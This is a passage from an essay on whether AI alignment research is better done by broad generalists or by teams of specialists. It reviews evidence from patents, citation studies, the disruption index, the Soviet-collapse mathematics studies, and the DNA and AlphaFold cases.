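Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on the design with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, but Federico Faggin did. Jones calls it "one person's inspiration, but several people's invention". Both sides of the argument over alignment can use this example, because the team was necessary but the idea came from one person, and in Jones's model people with narrower knowledge have fewer ideas. Jones also assumes that forming and running a team costs nothing and that specialists can combine their knowledge, so the model is not evidence that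 they can.

### What the patents show

Jones compared the model with about 2.1 million patents that the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. The mean number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, and it rose in all 36 technology categories.

Jones measured how long inventors spend learning by their age when they first appear in the patent records. The records of inventors' names start in 1975, so an older person's first appearance may not be their first invention. Jones therefore limited the sample to 6,541 people who first appeared after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35. Their average age at first appearance rose by 0.66 years per decade.

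To measure specialisation, he checked how often solo inventors changed technological field from one patent to the next. He left out teams because a narrow specialist can appear in many fields by joining different teams. On average, the solo inventors changed field a little more than half the time, and the rate fell by about three percentage points per decade, or 6% of its average. This result covers patents up to 1993, and only inventors who applied for their next patent within three years.

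These inventors started later and also seemed to become more specialized. Jones's argument depends on both changes. If people study for longer and the amount to learn stays the same, they should become broader, so the combination is hard to explain unless there was more to learn.

He also compared technologies at a given time, measuring depth by counting the patents that each patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In deeper areas, teams were larger and inventors switched fields less. The average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every area, as the model predicts. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement-device patents 1.41, yet inventors in the two areas started at 29.9 and 29.5.

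The evidence about age is the weakest part. Jones found birth dates by matching names and postcodes on a public website, which worked for only 7.5% of American inventors. The matched inventors aren't a random sample, because patent records give postcodes only for inventors who had not yet signed their rights over to an employer or anyone else. The comparison between technologies includes only people aged 23 to 33, so the average ages could not have differed by much. Jones found similar results with other age ranges, but no upward trend among people who started at 35 or later. Many inventors start that late. According to Brandeis University's *The Age of Invention*, 22% of first-time patent filers in a later study were over 50.

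Other records show a rise too. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors made their great contributions rose by about six years over the 20th century. But people can start later for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* cites figures from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The average age at which researchers with PhDs got their first grant there rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. That is 2.2 years per decade, more than three times the rise among Jones's inventors. The comparison is rough, since a ten-year age range would hide part of a large rise, but funders and universities probably cause some of the delay. This should affect patents less, because inventors don't need a grant committee's approval to apply for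 one.

*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) analysed 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by about 37% and the topics of individual papers became slightly narrower. If teams grow because each member knows less outside a speciality, as Jones argues, the range of topics each member covers should have narrowed too. Yet the recent work of established authors covered about as wide a range in 2019-2022 as in 2010-2014. This result may reflect the problem that led Jones to leave out teams, which is that a specialist who joins many large teams ends up as an author of papers on many subjects. It could also mean that teams are growing for other reasons, such as larger experiments.

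### How rare a polymath is

If 1 researcher in 1,000 is at the frontier of each of the four fields, and reaching one frontier doesn't make anyone more likely to reach another, then the share at all four is 1/1,000 to the fourth power, or one in a trillion. Among ten million researchers, the expected number is 0.00001. If 1 researcher in 10 has working knowledge of each field, again independently, then 1 in 10,000 has working knowledge of all four, or 1,000 of the ten million.

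Both numbers are too low, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Achiron describes an older round of PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, in which about 16.3% of students were top performers in at least one of reading, mathematics and science. If top performance were equally common in each subject and independent across them, about 0.02% of students would have been top performers in all three. The actual figure was 4.1%, about 200 times as high.

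Even one moderate correlation between traits can make people who rank high on all of them several times more common. Gignac's *The number of exceptional people* simulated 20 million people with realistic levels of intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. If the traits were unrelated, about 12 people per million would be in the top 2.3% on all three. With the correlations psychologists have measured, there were 85 per million, mostly because conscientiousness and emotional stability have a correlation of 0.42.

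The table below extends the same calculation to four fields. It gives the expected number of people among ten million researchers who meet the standard in all four, if talent in each field follows a bell curve. The middle column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of fields, which is a guess.

| Standard in each field | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
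| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | about 28 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | about 1,500 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | about 91,000 | 1,000,000 |

Polymaths could be almost nonexistent or fairly common, depending on the standard and the correlation used, and nobody has measured either for these four fields. A polymath only has to be able to contribute to each field, so the right standard is probably closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 1,000. But the table applies the correlation between talents to knowledge as well. People who are talented in one field tend to be talented in others, but time spent studying economics leaves less for philosophy, so the true numbers are likely to be lower than those in the table.

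Citation records allow a rough check for top researchers. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026) names the most influential researchers in 21 fields. It lists 226 people who qualified in exactly two fields and 29 who qualified in three or more. If the fields were independent, we would expect fewer than one person in ten million to qualify in two. Clarivate's totals imply that at most four people qualified in four or more. Many of the fields are closely related, such as immunology and microbiology, and philosophy isn't included. The standard is also far stricter than 1 in 1,000, with only 118 awards in computer science. And a researcher can earn citations in a second field through co-authors who supplied the knowledge.

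*Being the (Pareto) Best in the World*, an essay popular among alignment researchers, points out that it is much easier to be unbeaten at a combination of skills than at any one of them. With 100 specialities, only 100 people are the best at one, but there are thousands of pairs and far more triples, and most combinations have few competitors. Someone fairly good at both statistics and gerontology may be the best-qualified person in the world for a problem that needs both. This is good career advice, but the person who knows the most about all four fields of alignment could still know too little about each to solve the problem.

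### Ways around the burden

People who think one person can learn enough have three main replies to Jones.

One is that knowledge gets compressed. Astronomers once described the planets' paths with circles that moved on other circles, a system that took years to learn. After Copernicus put the sun at the centre and later astronomers replaced the circles with ellipses, students could skip nearly all of it. Jones accepts that a scientific revolution like this, or better teaching, could make a field quicker to learn. In the model, halving the depth lets a researcher cover twice as many fields in the same time. If *e* is 1, four fields then take 10 years instead of 20.

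The person who simplifies a subject usually has to learn the complicated version first, as Copernicus did, and the benefit goes to later students. So far, nobody has found a theory that simplifies the parts of economics and philosophy that matter for alignment. Simplification also doesn't always remove the old material. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein. Teaching presumably improved between 1975 and 1999, but the inventors Jones studied still started inventing later and switched fields less. AI systems that can explain a field on request may speed up learning more than textbooks did.

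Another reply is that newcomers can skip most of the old knowledge. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* warns them against thinking they must read all the literature first, because doing so can make it harder to think freely. There is some evidence for this outside alignment. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with a larger share of authors who had never published before tended to write more disruptive papers. This finding relies on the *disruption index*, which measures how far later papers cite a work without also citing the works it built on. A paper can score well on it without being right, and beginners may simply join the kinds of project that score well. They also often work with experienced people who know which old results matter, so someone on the team may still need the old knowledge.

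Machine learning researchers who are new to alignment often propose the same few ideas, such as training one AI system to find the flaws in another's plans. These ideas are reasonable, but each is a whole research programme with known difficulties, and someone who hasn't read the literature on those difficulties is likely to mistake the idea for a solution.

The most promising reply is that alignment is too new to have built up much for a newcomer to master. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes the field as still very new, and training programmes give some idea of how quickly people can contribute to it. The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that doesn't require previous experience, a PhD or a background in machine learning, and reports that over 80% of its earlier fellows produced papers. It says successful fellows have come from fields including physics,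 mathematics and cybersecurity. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic full-time.

MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, has a longer record. Its main programme lasts 12 weeks. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, only 10% of that winter's 63 participants had a PhD, and 48% were still studying for a degree. Some participants stay for an extension, and the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of a group of 36 published their results in some form. Conferences accepted 57% of those results, so roughly 15 of the 36 had a conference paper accepted. By 2026 the programme had supported over 500 researchers, who had co-authored more than 160 papers, according to *Applying to MATS*.

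These numbers would be impossible if reaching the frontier of alignment took five years, but they are partly a result of selection. The programmes choose strong applicants, many of whom have already spent years on a quantitative subject. Mentors also often supply the problem and know what others have tried. Publication is also a low bar. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 68% of the alumni surveyed had published alignment work during or since the programme, but the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. MATS warns that a later survey of 123 alumni leans heavily towards engaged and successful people.

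These programmes also don't test the premise about four fields. Anthropic's fellows work on empirical projects, mostly with existing models, and a physicist who can program may need little else. The fast start suggests that the alignment literature is shallow, but it isn't evidence that decision theory or economics is. The alignment literature won't stay shallow if thousands of new people are adding to it. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) notes, in a review of work on science after the Soviet collapse, that narrow researchers may even have the advantage in fast-moving subjects.

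A person can also avoid much of the burden by learning some fields less deeply. Jones's researchers can't do this, because they have to reach the frontier in everything they learn. But working knowledge of the neighbouring fields was enough for much of the work on shutdown and incentives. Suppose working knowledge takes a quarter as much learning as mastery. Someone who masters one field and gains working knowledge of the other three then learns 1.75 times as much as a specialist. If mastering one field takes 5 years, learning all four this way takes about 9 years when *e* is 1, 12 when it is 1.5 and 7 when it is 0.5. The quarter is a guess, and it may be too low for philosophy, where it can be hard to use a result without following the dispute around it. Even if working knowledge takes half as much learning as mastery, the total is 12.5 years when *e* is 1, which is long but feasible for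 someone who starts at twenty.

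## How broad researchers perform compared with narrow ones

Someone who spent about ten years reaching research level in one field and a working level in three others would know roughly what each field has to offer, but would not necessarily do better research than a specialist. Studies that compare broad and narrow researchers using records of papers and patents have reached conflicting results, partly because they measure success differently, and none of them use data from alignment.

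### Why breadth might help, and what it costs

To come up with an idea that joins two fields, someone has to think about results from both. Suppose one person knows 100 useful results in economics and 100 in machine learning. She can compare any result in one field with any in the other, which makes 10,000 possible pairs. An economist and a machine learning researcher who each know one set can only compare the results they mention to each other. If each mentions ten, they cover 100 pairs, or 1% of the total. Choosing the ten well would help, but each would need some idea of what the other is looking for. A machine learning researcher won't ask about Holmström and Milgrom's work on teachers' pay if she doesn't know it exists.

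Melero and Palomeras argue in *The Renaissance of the Renaissance Man?* that inventors combine knowledge best when one person has most of the relevant pieces. They also point out that a combination of two technologies can be new even if neither is at the frontier of its own field.

Narrow experience can also make people miss an easy answer. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all of which they could solve by the same laborious method. The next puzzles also had a much simpler solution. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) reports that nobody who had worked through the full set found it. Luchins warned another group to be careful after the first five puzzles, and more than 60% of them found the simpler solution. The warning helped, and it takes much less effort than learning another field,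 though the experiment is usually cited to show the dangers of expertise.

Breadth has drawbacks besides the loss of depth. A generalist has to learn what researchers in each field accept as good evidence and get to know people there. More of her attempts will probably fail, because it is hard to tell in advance which ideas from distant fields fit together. She also has to follow several literatures, and she falls further behind the faster they grow.

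### The disruption index

Citation counts measure how much attention a paper received, but not whether it opened a new direction or improved on an old one. The disruption index is the most popular tool for telling the two apart. It is based on the idea that if a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors will cite that paper instead of the older work.

To calculate the index, researchers sort later papers into three groups. *N*ᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index is

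*D* = (*N*ᵢ - *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

*D* runs from -1 to 1. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references. Then *D* = (60 - 20)/100 = 0.4, which is very disruptive for a real paper. If the first two numbers were swapped, *D* would be -0.4, and the paper would count as developing existing work.

Suppose the author had also cited a textbook, and 900 unrelated papers cite that textbook but not her paper. *N*ₖ rises from 20 to 920, and *D* falls to 40/1,000 = 0.04, a tenth of its previous value, even though the paper's content is the same.

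Gaps in the data can instead raise a paper's score. If a database has no references for a paper, *N*ⱼ and *N*ₖ are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) shows that such papers can reverse the result of a test. Researchers had tried to validate the index by checking that review articles, which summarise existing work, score lower than the papers they review. The reviews did score lower, but when the papers with no recorded references were removed, the reviews came out as more disruptive. The removed papers made up 0.56% of the reviews and 2.48% of the papers they cited.

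Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, ran a broader test on 10.7 million papers. They used five sets of honoured papers, including work associated with Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards, and measured how often an honoured paper scored higher than another paper chosen at random. Chance would give 50%. The disruption index averaged 47% across the five sets, while plain citation counts averaged 95%. The index scored 53% on Nobel papers and 25% on *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year.

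The test is a bit unfair, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Committees don't give prizes for disruption itself, and prize-winning papers are cited very heavily, so citation counts were bound to do well. But a measure of new directions in science should do more than three percentage points better than chance on Nobel Prizes. A variant that puts a later paper in the second group only if it cites at least five of the references scored 81%. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, had already concluded that this variant agrees better with other evidence than the original.

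Researchers still disagree about what the index shows about teams. A well-known 2019 paper used it to conclude that small teams disrupt science and large teams develop it. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute most of that result to the effect in the textbook example, because large teams cite more references. When they scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results, the finding reversed. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied that the original pattern holds among papers with the same number of references, and that Huang and Xie's measure rises with that number. Zhou and colleagues found that both measures depend on the number of references, in opposite directions. Two reasonable versions of the index therefore lead to opposite conclusions about team size, and findings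 about generalists that rely on the index need the same caution.

### Generalists over a whole career

The largest comparison of generalists and specialists relies on this index. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, used 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. They couldn't just count the fields each scientist had published in, because people who write more papers usually touch more fields. Instead they measured how quickly the number of fields, *F*, grows with the number of papers, *N*:

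*F* ~ *N*^*β*

Broader scientists have a higher *β*. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a *β* of 0.72. Each time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65% (2^0.72 ≈ 1.65). The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a *β* of 0.23, so his number of fields grew by only about 17% with each doubling.

Lin, Risha and colleagues then studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and measured how likely each paper was to be among the most disruptive 5%. The chance fell with age for everyone, but it was higher throughout for the broadest quarter of scientists than for the narrowest quarter. Late in their careers, the broadest quarter were about as likely to write such a paper as the narrowest quarter had been at the start of theirs.

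The generalists also published substantially fewer papers per year, and they have become rarer in all ten disciplines examined. *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, an earlier draft from the same group (Risha, Lin and colleagues), uses a simpler definition, counting people as generalists if no single field accounts for half of their papers. By that definition, the share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s.

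The result most directly relevant to alignment comes from Lin, Risha and colleagues, who compared all-generalist, all-specialist and mixed teams. Among papers that cited the same number of fields, those by all-generalist teams were the most likely to be highly disruptive. In the earlier draft, they were an estimated 31% more likely to be so than papers by all-specialist teams, after adjusting for team size, year and the members' average career age. If 1 in 20 papers by specialist teams were highly disruptive, about 1 in 15 by generalist teams would be.

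That is a useful advantage, but lower output could cancel it. A researcher whose papers are each 31% more likely to be disruptive still produces fewer disruptive papers if her output is more than about 24% lower. Alignment may need only a few good ideas, so the number a person has in ten years matters as well as the average quality of her papers.

Both teams in this comparison draw on equally many fields, so the generalists' advantage doesn't come simply from citing more widely. Papers that cited more fields were less likely to be disruptive, whoever wrote them. But those papers probably also have longer reference lists, and if Huang and Xie are right, that alone would lower their disruption scores. Lin, Risha and colleagues suggest that generalists do well because they keep renewing the basis of their work. The paper a generalist cites most often tends to be one she found recently, whereas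 specialists more often keep relying on papers from early in their careers. This explanation does not fit the idea that generalists do well because they have more pairs of ideas to compare.

These findings are correlations, and several things other than breadth could explain them. Unusually able people may both have better ideas and find it easier to enter new fields. An early success may give someone the reputation and funding to work on whatever they like, in which case the disruptive work causes the breadth. *β* also describes a whole career, so it includes papers written after the ones whose disruptiveness it is supposed to explain. And the comparison covers only careers of 40 years or more, so it leaves out people who tried to be generalists and had to leave research before then.

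The index may also favour newcomers to a field because of what they cite. A physicist who moves into biology may cite physics papers that biologists never read. Biologists who cite her paper won't also cite those physics papers, so her paper's *N*ⱼ is low even if it hasn't displaced any work in biology.

### The collapse of the Soviet Union

The collapse of the Soviet Union helps show whether breadth causes better work, because it changed researchers' circumstances without their choosing it. Soviet mathematicians led the world in some areas, but their government largely kept them from publishing abroad, travelling or working with foreigners. In the few years after about 1990, their results reached the rest of the world. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he asked a Soviet mathematician,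 who told him that colleagues at home had worked a lot on similar problems.

This influx of knowledge was much larger in some areas of mathematics than in others, and neither Soviet nor Western mathematicians expected it. Two groups of researchers, both including Florenta Teodoridis, compared the areas it changed most with those it changed least. Both groups excluded papers by Soviet authors to measure how other mathematicians reacted.

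Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, tested Jones's burden of knowledge. If Jones is right, a sudden increase in knowledge should make people specialise and work together more. They ranked 33 areas of pure mathematics by how much Soviet mathematicians had published in each, relative to Americans, and compared the top three with the bottom three. Between the 20 years before 1990 and the 20 years after, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the top three areas and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the bottom three. After adjusting for differences between areas and years, they found that teams grew about 8% more where the Soviet contribution was large.

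The timing fits, since the gap in team size between the two groups was stable for two decades, began to widen in 1990 and became statistically clear about eight years later. Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich areas also became narrower. The number of sub-areas they had published in over the previous five years fell by 7% relative to the others. The fall was only 1% when Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, so most of the narrowing seems to have come from a change in who was publishing.

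Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians had moved to Japan. This is evidence against the explanation that Soviet emigrants caused the pattern by making jobs scarcer. The result is weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when they use all 33 areas and a continuous ranking. Still, it is better evidence for Jones than the long-run trends in patents, because changes in funding or communication are unlikely to have affected only these areas in that particular year. It shows that more knowledge leads people to form larger teams, but not that the teams did better work than a broad individual would have done.

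Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili's study addresses that question more directly. They followed 6,358 mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They defined specialists as those who had published in only one of the 33 areas before the collapse, and generalists as the most diversified 10%. The main outcome was each person's yearly number of papers, with each paper counted as one plus its later citations.

They used a *triple difference*. They measured how specialists' output changed relative to generalists' after the collapse, both in the areas that the Soviet results hardly changed and in the areas that those results changed most, and then compared the two changes. This removes differences that existed before 1990 and trends that affected specialists or generalists in every area.

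In the slow-moving areas, specialists' output fell by 22% relative to generalists'. In the fast-moving areas, specialists gained 83% on generalists compared with the slow areas, which is not the same as an 83% lead. The table below combines the estimates, showing each group's output relative to its own level before the collapse, with generalists in slow areas set to 100.

| | Slow-moving areas | Fast-moving areas |
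|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

In the fast areas, specialists were about 43% ahead of generalists (90/63), relative to where each had started. Most of this change came from the generalists, who did 37% worse in fast areas than in slow ones, while the specialists did 16% better. The results were similar when Teodoridis and colleagues matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar records before the collapse, and when they counted only papers in the top 5% by citations.

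Part of the generalists' loss may have had little to do with the quality of their ideas. In the fast areas, they had 31% fewer collaborators than generalists in slow areas, again relative to before. People apparently preferred to work with specialists who had mastered the new material. A generalist hired into an alignment team would face less of this competition.

### Does alignment resemble the fast areas or the slow ones?

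Some parts of alignment change much faster than others. AI companies release new models every few months, and findings about how a particular model behaves can be out of date within a year. Decision theory, contract theory and moral philosophy change slowly, and a theorem from 2015 can still be the natural starting point for work on incentives. If the pattern among the mathematicians holds in alignment, specialists should have the advantage in experimental work on current models, and generalists in finding uses for existing ideas from the slower fields.

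I would not put much weight on this result, because the generalists in the study weren't very general. Someone who had split ten papers evenly between two areas of pure mathematics would have counted as one. Those areas share a technical language and a standard of proof, but machine learning and moral philosophy share neither, so covering both takes more work. It may also be more useful, because fewer people have already looked for connections between them.

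The advantage of specialists depends on the kind of change in a field as well as its speed. Soviet results added to what Western mathematicians knew without overturning it, so specialists' existing knowledge helped them absorb the results. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in a scientific revolution, when discoveries undermine a field's foundations and specialists may be the slowest to adapt. The case for specialists in alignment, a fast-moving field, is therefore stronger if today's training methods carry over to much more capable systems. If those methods fail, there is less reason to think that years spent mastering them will help.

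### What happens when researchers change fields

Specialists who join an alignment team usually have to move some distance from their earlier work, and so do people who set out to become polymaths. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that research tends to have less impact when researchers move away from what they did before. This *pivot penalty* holds across fields, career stages, funding arrangements and levels of productivity.

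This pattern also held during the COVID-19 pandemic, which is perhaps the closest parallel to alignment because researchers from many fields turned to an urgent new problem at once. Hill and colleagues conclude that science has great and growing difficulty adapting to new opportunities and threats.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a PhD outside their previous discipline are less likely to be admitted and less likely to graduate. The true effect on graduation may be larger than reported, because a good admissions committee accepts only the outsiders who are most likely to succeed.

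Depth is also associated with more citations. Nee and colleagues examined 959 papers, each with one randomly chosen author who already had a publication record. They measured depth by how much that author had previously published in the paper's subfield, and breadth by how widely the author's earlier work ranged. An increase of one standard deviation in depth was associated with about 8% higher citation impact, adjusted for field and year. The same increase in breadth was associated with 2% higher impact, with a margin of error from -5% to 9%. They found no sign that breadth makes depth more valuable, as it would if the ideal researcher were deep in one field and broad across others, but with 959 papers they could have missed a modest effect.

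These findings and the ones about disruptive generalists can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a paper can score well on the disruption index with few citations. Moving into a new field may lower a paper's expected impact while raising the chance that it starts something new. Moving once also differs from moving throughout a career, since a habitual generalist has had practice at learning new fields.

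The pivot penalty partly supports the case for specialist teams. An economist who brings contract theory to an alignment team stays closer to her earlier work than one who retrains as a machine learning researcher, so her work should lose less impact. But Hill and colleagues found the penalty across different collaboration contexts, so a team may not protect its members from it entirely. A move can still be worthwhile despite the penalty on average impact if the new problem matters much more than the old one.

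### Generalists inside teams

A team can cover several fields with specialists in each, or with people who each know several. Melero and Palomeras compared these two kinds of team in the American electrical and electronics industry, using patent applications filed between 1985 and 1999 by 39,894 teams of inventors at 1,987 firms.

Each inventor's earlier patents indicated which technological classes she knew. *Team variety* was the number of classes in which at least one member had experience, and *average breadth* was the average number of classes a member had worked in. Three inventors who each know one different class have a team variety of 3 and an average breadth of 1. If all three know all three classes, variety stays at 3 but average breadth rises to 3. The question is whether the second team does better when both teams have the same amount of past patenting.

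Patents from teams with greater average breadth were cited slightly more. Each additional class of average breadth went with 2.36% more citations, so the second team's patent in the example would be expected to get about 5% more than the first's. When breadth was measured in broader technological categories instead of classes, each additional category went with 3.66% more citations. Once Melero and Palomeras took average breadth into account, team variety had no significant effect. Adding a specialist from another field didn't measurably help unless the members' own knowledge overlapped more.

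They adjusted for the number and quality of the members' earlier patents and compared teams within the same firm. That rules out some explanations, such as better firms employing broader people, but managers may still have given the most promising projects to their most versatile inventors. Variety and average breadth are also highly correlated (0.87), which makes their effects hard to separate even in a large sample.

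Unusual combinations of ideas seem to account for little of the benefit. Melero and Palomeras measured a patent's originality by how many different classes it drew on, and this explained only about 10% of the effect of breadth. They infer that generalists help mostly by improving cooperation, because people who know some of each other's fields understand each other more easily, have fewer unproductive conflicts and can tell when a colleague isn't doing enough work. This is a guess by elimination, since patent records don't show how the inventors talked to each other. If it is right, specialists might get some of the same benefit by learning the basics of one another's fields.

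Melero and Palomeras narrowed the claim in the version they published three years later, *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (2015). They expected generalists to help most where no well-defined method exists for combining the different kinds of knowledge, and specialists to matter more where the method is known and the difficulty is adapting each part. Their evidence was consistent with this. Alignment as a whole belongs in the first category, because nobody knows how results from decision theory, economics and machine learning should fit together. Individual problems within it, such as extending a theorem about contracts, belong in the second.

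Melero and Palomeras also suggest that one generalist may be enough for a team, if that person combines the ideas, checks the others' work and settles disputes. This role is close to that of an integrator. But they measured only the average breadth of a team's members, so they could not test whether one generalist among specialists helps a team as much as having members who are all fairly broad.

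## How specialists combine what they know

Patent records show that teams whose members have broader knowledge do slightly better, but not how the inventors combine what they know. The case for specialist teams depends on that process, because a team can have all the knowledge needed to solve a problem and still fail to combine it.

### Five steps and how they fail

Suppose an economist, a machine learning researcher, a decision theorist and a philosopher want a rule for what an AI agent may do after they have tested it. They have to split the problem, translate their terms, exchange partial results, and find and resolve conflicts between those results. Real teams repeat these steps many times, in no fixed order.

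Splitting a problem among specialists fails when no one takes responsibility for one of the questions. For example, the economist proves that testing is useful if more capable systems are also better aligned, and expects the machine learning researcher to check whether they are. The machine learning researcher measures only capability and thinks the proof covers the rest. Both finish on time, and nobody notices the unchecked premise until someone writes up the conclusion. A team can also split a problem whose parts are too closely connected. It then has to redo work constantly, because whenever one person changes an assumption, the other three have to start again.

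Failures of translation are harder to see. To an economist, a reward is something the agent wants and will work for. In machine learning, it is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, and the trained network may not pursue it. A theorem about agents who pursue rewards therefore doesn't automatically apply to a model trained with rewards. The usual sign of a mistranslation is that people agree quickly and then make different predictions about the same concrete case.

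One remedy is a shared glossary. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review by an American scientific advisory body, recommends creating one and having members teach one another their main concepts. Teams that neglect this can have problems later. *Supporting effective collaboration in large transdisciplinary research teams* (2025), a post on the Evidence & Policy Blog, describes a large team that had trouble developing a common understanding of how it worked and what each member knew, which made it harder to reach consensus and limited the research the team could do.

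When people exchange results, they tend to discuss what everyone already knows and leave out what only one of them knows. They also pass on conclusions without the conditions they depend on. For example, an economist might tell a colleague that the best contract pays a fixed share of output, but leave out Carroll's assumption that the worst possible output is zero, which is the part that matters for AI. The others often learn what was left out when a specialist sees the finished design and says she could have warned them months ago.

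Someone has to understand two results well enough to notice that they contradict each other. If nobody does, the contradiction stays in the team's design, and there may be no sign of it until the design fails. This is probably the most dangerous failure for alignment, at least if capable systems exploit every weak point.

A team that has noticed a clash can still resolve it badly. The National Academies warn of *disciplinary capture*, in which one field overrides the others in the team's decisions. In the example, the philosopher might object that the tests ignore people affected by the agent who don't own it, and the team might drop the objection because nobody can quantify it. A warning sign is a final result that experts in one field admire but experts in another would reject at once.

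### The structure of DNA

James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix in April 1953, using knowledge from at least four fields.

Watson had trained as a geneticist and Crick as a physicist. Genetics gave them a reason to study DNA. Oswald Avery's group had shown in 1944 that DNA could carry a hereditary trait from one bacterium to another, so its structure had to store information and allow copying. Physics helped them interpret the X-ray evidence, since Crick had helped work out the pattern that X-rays make when they scatter off a helix.

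Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist at King's College London, and her student Raymond Gosling provided the measurements by taking exceptionally clear X-ray pictures of DNA. Bases are the four kinds of chemical unit whose order carries the genetic information. Neighbouring bases were 0.34 nanometres apart and the molecule's structure repeated every 3.4 nanometres, so each chain had ten bases per turn. Franklin also concluded that the phosphate groups, part of the backbone, were on the outside.

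The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine, but he couldn't explain why.

Watson and Crick's first model of DNA, in late 1951, failed because Watson misremembered Franklin's data. He had heard her give a talk but took no notes, and he recalled far less water in her samples than she had reported. The two men built a model with three chains and the phosphates in the middle, held together by metal ions. Franklin, a specialist, found the problem in one visit. She pointed out that water would surround the ions and stop them from holding anything together.

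By February 1953, Watson and Crick had a model with two chains and the phosphates on the outside, but they still had to fit the bases between the chains. Watson tried pairing each base with another of the same kind. But adenine and guanine are larger than thymine and cytosine, so the pairs had different widths, and the backbone would have to bulge in and out. The scheme also didn't explain Chargaff's ratios.

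Watson had copied the shapes of the bases from a textbook. Jerry Donohue, an American chemist who shared an office with him and Crick, told him the textbook was wrong. Some hydrogen atoms in the bases can sit in either of two places. Textbooks showed guanine and thymine in the *enol* form, with a hydrogen attached to an oxygen atom, but Donohue thought they were nearly always in the *keto* form, with that hydrogen on a nitrogen atom. The bases pair through hydrogen bonds, in which a hydrogen on one base is attracted to a suitable atom on the other, so misplacing a hydrogen changes which bases fit together.

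Watson cut new shapes out of cardboard, moved them around on his desk, and found that an adenine-thymine pair had the same outline as a guanine-cytosine pair. These pairs allowed the backbone to be regular and accounted for Chargaff's ratios. They also meant that each chain determined the other, which suggested how the molecule could be copied. Watson asked Donohue if he objected to the pairs, and he did not.

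Without Donohue, Watson would have been working with the wrong shapes for the DNA bases, but he didn't have to become a chemist to use the correction. It was a fact about where a few hydrogen atoms sit, which Donohue could explain in a conversation. Watson then found the pairs alone, as people who think the decisive idea has to come together in one head can point out. Philosophical knowledge about whose interests should count may not reduce to something a specialist can explain so briefly.

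Watson also had to decide whom to believe. In his memoir, *The Double Helix* (1968), he recalls that Donohue had no conclusive proof, only one relevant crystal structure. Watson believed him over the textbooks because he thought hardly anyone except Linus Pauling knew more than Donohue about hydrogen bonds. Pauling, perhaps the best chemist of the time and an unusually broad one, had just proposed a three-chain structure for DNA that contained a basic chemical error. Its phosphates kept hydrogens that they would lose in water, so the molecule would not have been an acid.

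The discovery is a poor model of teamwork in other respects. Franklin worked in a different laboratory, and Watson and Crick used her measurements without her knowledge.

### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. John Jumper and colleagues described the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

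Jumper, who led the team, had simulated proteins at a private laboratory and then taken a PhD in theoretical chemistry that combined protein physics with machine learning. Many of his colleagues were machine learning researchers, such as Olaf Ronneberger, who had helped invent a widely used network for analysing medical images. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist in Seoul, specialised in searching enormous collections of protein sequences. The team also relied on thousands of laboratory scientists outside it, because its network learned from a public database of protein structures that they had built over about fifty years.

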